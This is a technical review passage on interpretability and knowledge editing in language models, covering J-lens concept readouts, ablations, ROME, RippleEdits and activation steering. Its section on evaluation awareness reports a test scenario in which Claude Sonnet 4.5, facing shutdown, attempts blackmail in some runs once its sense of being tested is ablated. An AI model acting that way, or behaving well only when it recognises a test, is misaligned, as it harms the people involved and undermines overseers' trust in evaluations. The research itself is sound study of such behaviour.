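Each layer contains an MLP block, which processes every token position separately. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into these blocks and divided the size of the output by the typical size for random directions. This ratio, called the gain, was about 1 for J-lens vectors in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. It stayed near 1 in all layers for directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write.

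A high gain does not by itself identify a hub, because it could come from one very sensitive reader. In a second test, the researchers sorted 12,000 candidate feature directions into six equal groups by how closely each aligned with a few J-lens vectors. For each neuron, they then found the direction that best matched its input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17 percent of neurons. In the early part of the middle band, the most aligned group contained the best match for up to 42 percent of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6 percent.

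Anthropic's summary gives a factor of "about a hundred" in some parts of the network, but that figure is for connections to components, while the tenfold gain measures amplification by a whole MLP block. Neither figure shows that the readers serve different tasks. The gain test also feeds in each direction alone, and a block may respond differently when it receives the rest of the activation too.

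Only the attention heads in a layer copy information from one token position to another. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head in the middle layers on how strongly it passes on J-lens vectors and on whether each vector remains recognisable afterwards. The heads in the top 1 percent on both measures are the relay heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call "broadcast heads".

They then switched these heads off. At the worst-affected layers, 67 percent of the 25 highest-ranked J-lens words stayed among the top 25, compared with 86 percent when they switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers. The model's likeliest next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, against 2 percent for the random heads. The researchers also added a concept's vector to the activations on the user's message and asked the model to report any injected thought. Switching the heads off cut the success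 rate from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off random heads caused no similar drop. Testing only ordinary text prediction would therefore have revealed little damage.

### What fails when the J-space contents are gone

In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. They left out the vectors for tokens among the model's ten most likely outputs, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. They varied the severity by changing how many layers the ablation covered, and measured the effect on fourteen tasks.

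| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the normal score, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Well below the score of the smaller, unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, multi-step reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
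| Dependent on the form of the answer | School mathematics, which held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

Heavy ablation reduced accuracy to near zero on a set of multi-step reasoning questions that the normal model answered almost perfectly. Written steps probably helped in mathematics because the model could reread intermediate results instead of having to keep them in its activations.

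Developers often use MMLU to check whether an intervention has damaged general abilities, but here it would not have revealed the collapse in translation and summarising. MMLU and the trivia test both require factual knowledge, but only MMLU supplies possible answers to choose from, so the difference in results is not simply between knowledge and reasoning.

The same concept can also have different uses at different depths. In another experiment, a sentence implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. One task was to name that country, and the other was to name a different one. Removing France's J-lens vector from the early part of the middle band hardly affected the first task, but it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake in the second. Removing it from later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either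 task. An engineer who tested the early ablation only on the first task would have missed its effect on the second.

### Present in every task, used in some

A representation can be present without affecting the answer. The clearest demonstration is from Gurnee and colleagues, who gave the model short passages in a known language, such as Spanish, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks.

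The researchers then swapped the model's representation of Spanish for its representation of French. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". Its answer for a famous author who wrote in the language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the old currency changed from the peseta to the franc. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the model's answers in essentially every trial when it had to name the language or something associated with it, but largely did not affect how it continued the text or detected inserted sentences.

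The lens therefore has the same limit as a probe. A change can also leave a model inconsistent. Here the model labeled the passage French but continued it in Spanish. Something similar may happen when editing a fact changes a model's answer to a direct question but not its answers to related ones.

However, the researchers made the swap only on the tokens of the question, so the model could still have taken the language from the unaltered passage when it continued the text. A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The model read passages with line breaks at a regular width and had to continue them, state the width, or give the first letter of that number. This time the swap covered every position and changed numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties. The stated width went from 46 to 65, and the first letter from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. The two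 experiments together are more convincing than either alone, but in the second, no numbers appeared in the readout when the model was simply continuing the text, so the swap had little to change.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt calls for, and bypasses it for routine processing. They acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a model will use the J-space for an unfamiliar task.

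### Removing evaluation awareness also changed conduct

One of the interventions had consequences for safety testing. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day. It also learns that the executive is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. While the model reads the emails, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens readout, which suggests that it represents the situation as staged.

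Gurnee and colleagues chose 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", and removed their J-lens directions at all positions in the middle layers. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation. With it, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs (7 percent). In most of the other runs, the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

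So a change aimed at awareness also changed the model's behaviour. The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a simpler explanation in the external commentary. The ablation may have made the model less likely to write words such as "test", and since a model builds on its own text, the missing words could have changed what it did next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it did not mention a test.

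The results give this argument some support. About 52 of the 180 normal runs contained no mention of a test. If leaving out any mention of a test were enough to cause blackmail in 7 percent of runs, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be only about 2 percent. That calculation treats the runs as independent, although they came from only six prompts.

Another possibility is that the ablation removed more than awareness of tests. "Fake" also appeared in the readouts when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and when Opus 4.6 was inventing a software bug to report. "Fictional" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 played a character. The same directions may therefore help models recognise fraud or keep track of a role. The blackmail experiment measured neither ability, and it compared the ablated model only with the normal one, not with a model that had lost 28 unrelated directions.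 It shows that the ablation can lead to harmful conduct, but not that the model would behave this way if it simply believed the situation was real.

Training that put ethical concepts into the J-space made Claude Haiku 4.5 more honest in later tests.

### Concepts the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it works best for concepts that a single token can name. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary and appears in the readout only as "black". On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, readouts and swaps were much less reliable when naming that step took several tokens.

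Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's activations at points where that word would naturally come next, then adjusted the result to separate it from other words. When they used the lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as "German" instead of "Russian". Swapping only the first fragments of the two names had not produced this answer. The method requires a word list in advance, and it sometimes picks up the final answer too early, instead of the intermediate step.

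A single concept can also involve several J-lens vectors. After the model read only the word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Swapping one vector may therefore leave much of the concept unchanged. Nanda expects the same problem with ablations, since the lens only approximates the directions that the model uses. Even if the model can still do a task after a J-lens vector is removed, the task may depend on the concept.

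These are reasons to treat the measured number of readers as a minimum. Another is that the J-space accounts for only a small share of the variance in activations, and the rest may also contain hubs that the lens cannot identify.

### Results from other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. They built their lens from only 25 prompts, so the method takes little enough compute for other groups to use.

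They considered the core claims replicated, but the results were uneven. Swapping concepts had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The multilingual test worked, both for reading concepts and for changing answers. The layers fell into less distinct bands than in Claude. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, though Nanda thinks experimental error or the weaker model could explain this.

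The most important difference is that, in multi-step recall, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were related in a simple linear way. The replication therefore does not rule out that the intermediate concept's vector directly supplies part of the answer, a possibility the timing test in Claude was meant to exclude.

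Nanda also suggests a reason for hubs to form. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, a later question could be about his sport or his city, so it is useful to look up several facts at once. Many later computations may need "basketball", and many players' names can produce it. A consistent direction for "basketball" lets all of those computations read it, whichever name produced it. A shared direction is less useful for a concept that only one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads.

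In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to models that process both images and text. They built one lens for the part of the model that encodes the image and another for the part that produces language. Both lenses give scores for words in the same vocabulary. For the language part, they gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight in the average, because image tokens would otherwise dominate it.

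They found that changing a concept could redirect answers to visual questions that take several reasoning steps, and could affect several kinds of later reasoning. The effects were generally stronger when they represented a concept with a set of related words instead of one name, which supports the idea that swapping a single vector misses part of the concept. Similar patterns appeared across model families and sizes, although the models were organised differently internally. Together with the work on Qwen, this makes it unlikely that only Claude has shared, readable concepts.

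### Testing what a reader does with the information

Even a successful swap may not show whether a later part of the model combines the new concept with information stored in that part or only passes on an answer that another part has already computed. Changing the concept can alter many different answers if later parts combine it with other information, but may alter only one if they just pass on a finished answer.

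He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, designed a test in which these possibilities lead to different outputs. One part of a small network represents who holds each object, and another represents where each person is. In the first input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. They run the network on the first input, but replace the message between the two parts with the one from the second input, and then ask where the football is.

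| What the receiving part does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Passes on the second input's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

The test identified the right process in all 4,096 cases when it was first checked on networks built either to pass on answers or to combine information. It was then applied to a language model with 6.9 million parameters, whose parts can communicate only through a shared workspace. Replacing the message produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent normally. A version with three receiving parts, each with different knowledge, is close to a direct test for a hub. Replacing one message made all three give their own correct combined answers in 84 percent of cases, against 3 percent normally.

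A shared channel does not guarantee this result. Two networks had the same design but different training data, and one learned to combine information while the other learned to pass on finished answers. A network with another design hardly used its shared channel. Disabling the channel left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct.

He and Wu also found that ablation tests can understate how much a model uses a workspace. They gave two models a second route for the same information and trained them so that either route was enough. Replacing the workspace's message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined type, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of matching size, so the models were using the workspace. Yet disabling the workspace lost them only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, because they could use the other route.

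This makes the fourteen-task ablation in Claude harder to interpret. The tasks that the ablation left intact may not use the J-space, or they may use it but have another way to get the answer when its contents are removed. In the second case, putting a wrong concept there could damage a task even though removing the original concept does not. Replacing a concept is therefore a better test than deleting it when the planned intervention will also replace something.

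He and Wu ran part of their test on an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at a point where the model writes a name and later looks it up in a table. Replacing the name's representation raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. They name workspace-like representations in large models as the natural next target but have not yet applied the test to the J-space. That would require, for each task, pairs of inputs that give three different answers and a known place where one computation passes its result to another.

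## Editing a fact

Swapping concepts inside a running model affects only the current prompt. An engineer can change an answer permanently by editing the model's weights. Locate-and-edit methods look for a layer where the model seems to retrieve the fact, then rewrite part of that layer. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They tested it on models that are now old, but researchers still use it as a baseline, and its equations show how much an edit to one fact affects others.

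### How ROME rewrites a layer

To find where a model looks up facts, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's tokens, which made the right answer less likely, and then restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring activations just before the answer helped, as expected, but so did restoring activations at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers, where the effect came mostly from the MLP blocks.

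An MLP block has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns the incoming activation into a vector k, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store of facts: the key identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model knows about it. ROME changes only W, in three steps:

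1. Find the subject's key, k\*. The engineer runs 50 short texts that end with the subject's name through the model and averages the keys at the name's last token.
2. Find a new value, v\*. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the block's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a".
3. Write the pair into the matrix, replacing W with

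Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

C is the covariance of the keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. It shows which directions are most common among ordinary keys. Many matrices would turn k\* into v\*, and the edited matrix is the one that changes the values of ordinary keys least, measured by the total squared change.

The choice of layer seems to matter less than the tracing suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing places facts and where edits work. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ROME on GPT-J. Edits made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100 percent of cases at layer 5 and 94 percent at layer 20, but the layer 20 edits often failed on reworded questions.

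### How much of the edit leaks

The new matrix also acts on every other key. For another key k, the value changes by

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The first factor is the change made to the edited subject. The second is a number that scales this change up or down for every other key. It equals 1 when k = k\*, as intended.

Suppose C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, with k\* = (1, 0) and k = (0.3, 0.95). Their overlap is 0.3, so 30 percent of the change to the value for k\* also applies to the value for k. If the edit adds (2, 0) to the value for k\*, it also adds (0.6, 0) to the value for k.

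The covariance reduces leaks along directions that many keys share. For example, k\* = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and k = (0.8, 0, 0.6) overlap only in their first number. If C is the identity, the leak is 64 percent. If ordinary text uses the first direction heavily, so that C has 9, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the top of the fraction is 0.64/9 = 0.071 and the bottom is 0.071 + 0.36 = 0.431, so the leak falls to 16 percent. Whether a leak of that size changes an answer depends on the computations that read the value.

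For other questions about the same subject, the fraction is close to 1. These models process text from left to right, so the key at the end of "The Space Needle" cannot depend on whether the words that follow are about its city or its architect. The edit therefore adds nearly the full change in both cases, and only a good choice of v\* can keep the model's answer about the architect from changing. The penalty in the second step helps, but it uses only one kind of prompt.

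In the original tests, the edits had little effect on other subjects. Meng and colleagues checked subjects for which the old answer was still correct, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The share of these tests in which the model preferred the correct answer fell from 78.1 to 75.4 percent in GPT-2 XL and from 83.0 to 78.9 percent in GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced it to 40.4 percent in GPT-2 XL and 10.3 percent in GPT-J.

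### Testing the consequences: RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for the consequences of an edit, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024). They say it contains 5,000 edits, but the three groups they list add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Their running example gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of their six criteria test whether facts that follow from the edit also change, and the last two test facts that should stay the same.

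The scores are percentages for LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the popular subjects.

| Criterion | Example | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe | 16.2 | 67.6 |
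| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson now include Carminowe | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same | 20.6 | 78.0 |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer beforehand. The model therefore lost about four in five of the subject's other facts in this group after ROME's edits. This is consistent with a leak fraction near 1 for the same subject, though the benchmark did not measure the leak. The preservation score for random facts was 17.8 percent, so the perfect score was not typical.

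They also tested two other editors. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a local edit, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts and several layers. They used three other models, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but did not run every method on every model. In GPT-2 XL, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1 against 26.5 percent on average) but lower on the first type of composition (17.0 against 37.9 percent).

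The prompt method put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before the question and changed no weights. Across the three groups of edits, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points in LLaMA and more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. The researchers also ran it on GPT-3, whose weights they could not access.

Cohen and colleagues say little about why this worked best, but two reasons are plausible. One is that the weights don't change, so the stored facts don't either. The other is that the model processes the new entity's name as ordinary text, so it can form its usual representation of that entity for later computations to use. The prompt can still interfere with the model's answers, which may explain why relation specificity was below 100 percent.

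These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the benchmark is still in use. One weakness is that different editors may succeed on different edits, so their scores can come from different questions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a version of MEMIT often failed to insert names several tokens long. Restricting the comparison to edits that worked under both versions of the method left only eight or nine per model for testing logical generalization.

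### Edits that conflict

Two edits can each work on their own and still leave the model inconsistent. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, then changed Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. After the second edit, "Marie's husband is Jacques" should become less likely. In GPT-J, fine-tuning cut its probability by 97 percent on average across such pairs of edits, while ROME cut it by less than 0.1 percent.

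The leak formula suggests that this happens because the second edit uses the key for Jacques, while a question about Marie's husband uses the key for Marie, which receives little of the change. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction.

In a second test, Li and colleagues edited the language of *Hamlet* in the model from English to French, and then Shakespeare's language from French to German. They wanted the edited model to give German as the language of *Hamlet* and still give *Hamlet* as a notable work by Shakespeare. ROME reduced the probability of the fact linking *Hamlet* to Shakespeare by 81 percent on average in GPT-J. MEND, which did the least damage, reduced it by 43 percent.

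Reversing an edit may not restore the model either. Li and colleagues chose questions with several correct answers, such as where someone studied, replaced one answer with a false one and then put it back. After these edits, made with ROME in GPT-J, 67 to 79 percent of the other correct answers were less likely than at the start. This figure overstates the damage because it includes tiny decreases, and random changes would make about half of the answers less likely. Writing several correct answers at once with MEMIT brought the figure below 4 percent, so most of the loss was avoidable. But on the harder questions, this method reduced the success rate of the edits from 99.7 to 80.3 percent.

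### Distorted geometry

Like the days of the week, the months of the year lie roughly on a circle in a model's activations, and moving one month can disturb the others. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect in a two-layer model trained on invented facts about 2,048 entities. The facts placed the entities on three separate rings. For example, a fact might be that one entity is two places clockwise from another. The model's activations formed matching rings.

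They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit:

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where D is the table of distances and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose three entities start at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and an edit moves the last one to 3. The three distances go from 1, 1 and 2 to 1, 2 and 3, so R = √2/√6, or about 0.58.

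ROME edits meant to correct mistakes in the small model lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average. Edits that inserted false facts had more varied effects. Accuracy on another ring fell by about 2 points when the new answer was one place from the true one, and by 67 points when it was two places away. R rose about fifteenfold as that distance increased from one place to four. Across the corrective edits, R accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy.

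The same trend appeared in Llama 3 8B. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the order of the months, moving the answers by one, two or three months. The larger the move, the more it distorted the circle and reduced accuracy on a general reasoning benchmark.

Nishi and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that distortion causes the damage, but not proof. The size of the edit could also explain the damage. The leak fraction does not depend on v\*, but the amount leaked does, since it is proportional to v\* − Wk\*. If a more distant answer needs a larger change in value, that change could increase both distortion and errors without distortion causing the errors. Comparing near and distant edits of equal size would help separate these explanations.

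### Damage from one edit and from thousands

A single edit can damage a whole model. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text well. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and to more than a million in extreme cases. In the newer LLaMA-3.2, perplexity rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

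Small leaks can also accumulate. Suppose each edit leaks 1 percent of its change to the same unrelated key, and all the changes are the same size. After 1,000 edits, the leaks add up to ten full edits if they all point the same way. If their directions are random, the total is typically about √1000 × 0.01, or a third of one edit. The damage therefore depends on the directions of the leaks as well as the number of edits.

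*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) traces collapse to the dominant singular directions of a weight matrix, the directions it amplifies most. Repeated edits progressively distort these directions. Filtering out the parts of each update that interfere with them preserved general abilities better. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3-8B after 2,000 to 20,000 successive edits. Fine-tuning and other baseline methods often produced broken text or lost facts, especially ones edited early. HiEdit, which edits different layers for different facts, still gave good answers after 20,000 edits.

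Making many edits thus does not inevitably cause collapse. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that the recent editing methods that remain stable over long runs all rescale their updates using running statistics from earlier edits. Removing this step caused immediate collapse. They also proved that combining the rescaling with a suitable form of regression limits the size of the updates and makes them increasingly close to perpendicular to one another. Early edits could even help later ones succeed.

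### Questions that need two facts

Answering "Which country is the world's tallest building in?" requires knowing which building is the tallest and where it stands. He et al. used ROME to change one of these two facts in GPT-J, then asked such questions without letting the model write out intermediate steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers edited | First fact edited | Second fact edited |
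|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 |
| Layer 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| Six layers between 5 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 |

The edits at layer 5 had mostly worked. When the researchers asked about the new fact directly but in different words, the model gave it in 92.5 and 79.7 percent of cases. He and colleagues attribute the low score for the second fact to timing. If the model needs several layers to work out which building is meant, an edit at layer 5 comes too early to supply the building's new location. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found a compatible pattern in GPT-2 Large, where MLP blocks contributed to two-step answers in layers 0 to 10 and again around layers 17 to 22.

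Copying the edit into six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. But in a separate test, the model preferred the right answer on 17.0 percent of neighbouring facts, down from 76.3 percent, and its text became much more repetitive.

A second stage of training after the edit can also help. In *EtCon* (2025), this stage raised two-step accuracy to 24.2 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for a fine-tuning baseline, but it could not repair a model that had already collapsed.

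### Why consequences go missing

These frequent failures are puzzling because replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of one country with that of another usually changed the answers that depended on the country. If many computations use the same concept, editing a fact should also change the answers that follow from it. One explanation is that the edit changes one way of looking up the fact, but not the concept that later computations use.

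Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this most directly. One edit changed the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya's citizenship to Latvia, so the official language of her country should have become Latvian. When asked for that language, a model fine-tuned on the new fact answered "Latvia". Another model, also trained on reasoning examples, a method from *CaKE* (2025), answered "Russian". After fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only about 30 percent of 213 such questions correctly, although they almost always gave the edited fact when asked directly.

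Shi then inserted the missing concept. At the end of the phrase describing the country, Shi replaced the activation with the one the unedited model produces for the country's name in "This is about Latvia". On fill-in-the-blank questions, this raised the accuracy of edited Qwen2.5 models from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. In many cases, therefore, the second step still worked but had not received the new country.

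Measurements of the activations are consistent with this. In Qwen2.5, at the layer where the second step finishes reading the country, the activation was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 percent of questions before the edit and only 38 percent after fine-tuning.

Shi's remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²,

where h is the edited model's activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the unedited model's activation for "Latvia". Another term keeps the activations for a few other people in place. Accuracy on the 213 questions rose to between 62 and 71 percent. In Qwen2.5, the model kept 66 percent of the neighbouring facts it had known, compared with 42 percent after plain fine-tuning. On the first type of composition in RippleEdits, LEGIBLE scored 49 to 63 percent and fine-tuning 26 to 30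 percent. Writing the concept in a form that other computations can read thus improved its consequences without extra damage to neighbours, although a third of those neighbours still broke.

ROME-style edits seem to fail differently. Shi also tested AlphaEdit, a relative of ROME that restricts the update to protect other knowledge. Models edited with AlphaEdit answered 46 to 53 percent of the 213 questions correctly, close to the unedited models' 51 to 54 percent with their original facts. But when the question only implied the subject of the edited fact, as "the world's tallest building" implies the Burj Khalifa, accuracy was between 2 and 12 percent. Based on the leak formula, the likely reason is that a description may not produce the key that the edit uses, or may identify the subject only after the edited layers. Shi did not compare the keys, so this explanation is an inference.

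Other evidence suggests that ROME-style edits leave the old lookup in place. Holmov and colleagues trained a single mask that removes 10 to 15 percent of the weights in a layer edited with ROME. On edits not used in training, the mask made the old answer more likely than the new one again in 68 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. They conclude that edits suppress old facts by drawing too much attention to the new signal. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) also identifies attention as the main source of support for new answers. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), an edit changed Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany, and "Germany" became the leading candidate by layer 24. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39.

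Holmov and colleagues say that suppression explains the missing consequences, but they did not test any of those consequences. A suppressed fact should also return in some failed answers, and it often does not. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits in LLaMA, only about a fifth gave the old answer. The model avoided answering in 45 percent, and the rest were other errors, so the old concept cannot fully explain the failures.

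Some failures have little to do with editing. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also reports that models can know both facts needed for a two-step question and still fail to combine them. Shi found that using LEGIBLE to rewrite a fact that Qwen2.5 already knew raised accuracy on new two-step questions from 75 to 89 percent. So even facts learned in ordinary training are not always in a form that the next step can use.

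The comparison with the country swap is also uneven. The swap replaced an entity at many positions and layers, and each question then needed only one more fact. An edit changes one property of an entity and depends on the model's own lookup to take effect. Swaps of an unspoken intermediate concept are a closer comparison, and they also usually worked, but in a much larger model and on different questions. The experiments support the lookup explanation for many fine-tuning failures, but the evidence that it extends to ROME is less direct. A stronger test would be to make the same change in one model with a ROME edit and with a swap, ask the same questions after each, and check whether inserting the new concept makes failed edits work.

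## Steering a behaviour

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations whatever text the model is processing, so it can affect every computation that reads those activations, whereas a ROME edit acts mainly when the model processes one subject's name. An engineer makes several choices in building and applying a steering vector, and each can cause unintended changes in the model's behaviour.

### Collecting contrasting examples

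The most common recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), starts with pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour. Raj used between 204 and 900 pairs per behaviour, each made of one question with two opposite answers. The engineer runs both versions through the model, records the activation at the answer, and averages the differences:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ from the one that does not.

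Anything that differs consistently between the two sets of examples ends up in v. Suppose the first number in an activation represents formality and the second represents the use of bullet points. If all the formal examples are reports with bullet points, the averages might be (3, 2) for the formal examples and (1, 0) for the informal ones. Then v is the difference, (2, 2), and adding it produces formal text full of bullet points. If both sets use the same layout, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 1), so v is (2, 0) and changes only formality.

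Answer letters can cause the same problem. If the target answer is always option A, the vector also encodes a preference for "A". This is one possible reason the steering effects in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* vanished when the answer coding was reversed.

Steering vectors for refusal often also capture the topic of the request. A common method subtracts the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, but these instructions differ in subject as well as in whether the model refuses them. *PatchBench* (2026) describes a cleaner contrast that pairs the same harmless request with the start of a refusal and with the start of a compliant reply. Adding the resulting vector to every prompt still noticeably worsened the answers to harmless ones. Better examples can remove unwanted content from a vector, but the vector still affects every prompt it is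 added to.

According to *Genesis Steering* (2026), steering works better when the two groups of activations lie far apart and the differences within pairs are consistent. Averaging the differences helps because the parts that disagree cancel. For example, (2, 1) and (2, −1) average to (2, 0).

### Directions with more than one meaning

Even perfectly matched pairs of examples cannot separate two behaviours that share a direction. If a model uses one direction both for agreeing with a user's opinion and for complying with a user's request, a steering vector built from examples of flattery will also affect refusals.

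A single word, such as "refusal", can also cover several representations. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that any one of several distinct directions is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, and that they work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five directions together did not reliably capture the behaviour. When an engineer finds a working refusal vector, other working vectors may therefore have fewer side effects.

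Some methods replace the average with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. If the examples differ more in topic than in the target behaviour, that direction may mainly represent topic.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

Raj first tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then tested a window of nine layers around the best one at more strengths. Raj chose the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions, and only then measured damage to other abilities. This keeps the selection simple, but a neighbouring layer might have given almost the same effect with less damage.

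The strength α means little without the size of the vector and of the activations. Raj therefore also reported the relative size of the push,

η = |α| m / r,

where m is the vector's length and r is the typical length of an activation at that layer. With m = 8 and α = 1.5, the push has length 12. That is 12 percent of an activation of length 100 but 30 percent of one of length 40.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing the steering strength α as ad hoc tuning. Too large a value makes the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts. All 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were coherent at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. At strength 1, only one answer was both coherent and harmful. The number of coherent, harmful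 answers can also be low at strength 5 because so few answers are coherent, so it should be reported with a coherence score.

A study that reports only average scores for the target trait can miss damage to the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering produced personality traits at least as well as prompting, but the steered answers scored 44 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. COAST, a method from *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026), looks for the least disruptive change to the model's representations that still has the required effect.

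### Adding a direction or projecting it out

The engineer can add the vector, which gives h + αv, or project the direction out, which gives

h − (d·h)d,

where d is the direction scaled to length 1. A third method, affine concept editing (ACE), projects the direction out and then puts back a fixed amount of it, namely the average amount in the examples without the behaviour.

Suppose d = (1, 0) and two inputs produce the activations (3, 1) and (1, 1). The activations for examples without the behaviour average 1 along d.

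| Operation | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Add (−2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Project out d | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Affine concept editing | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

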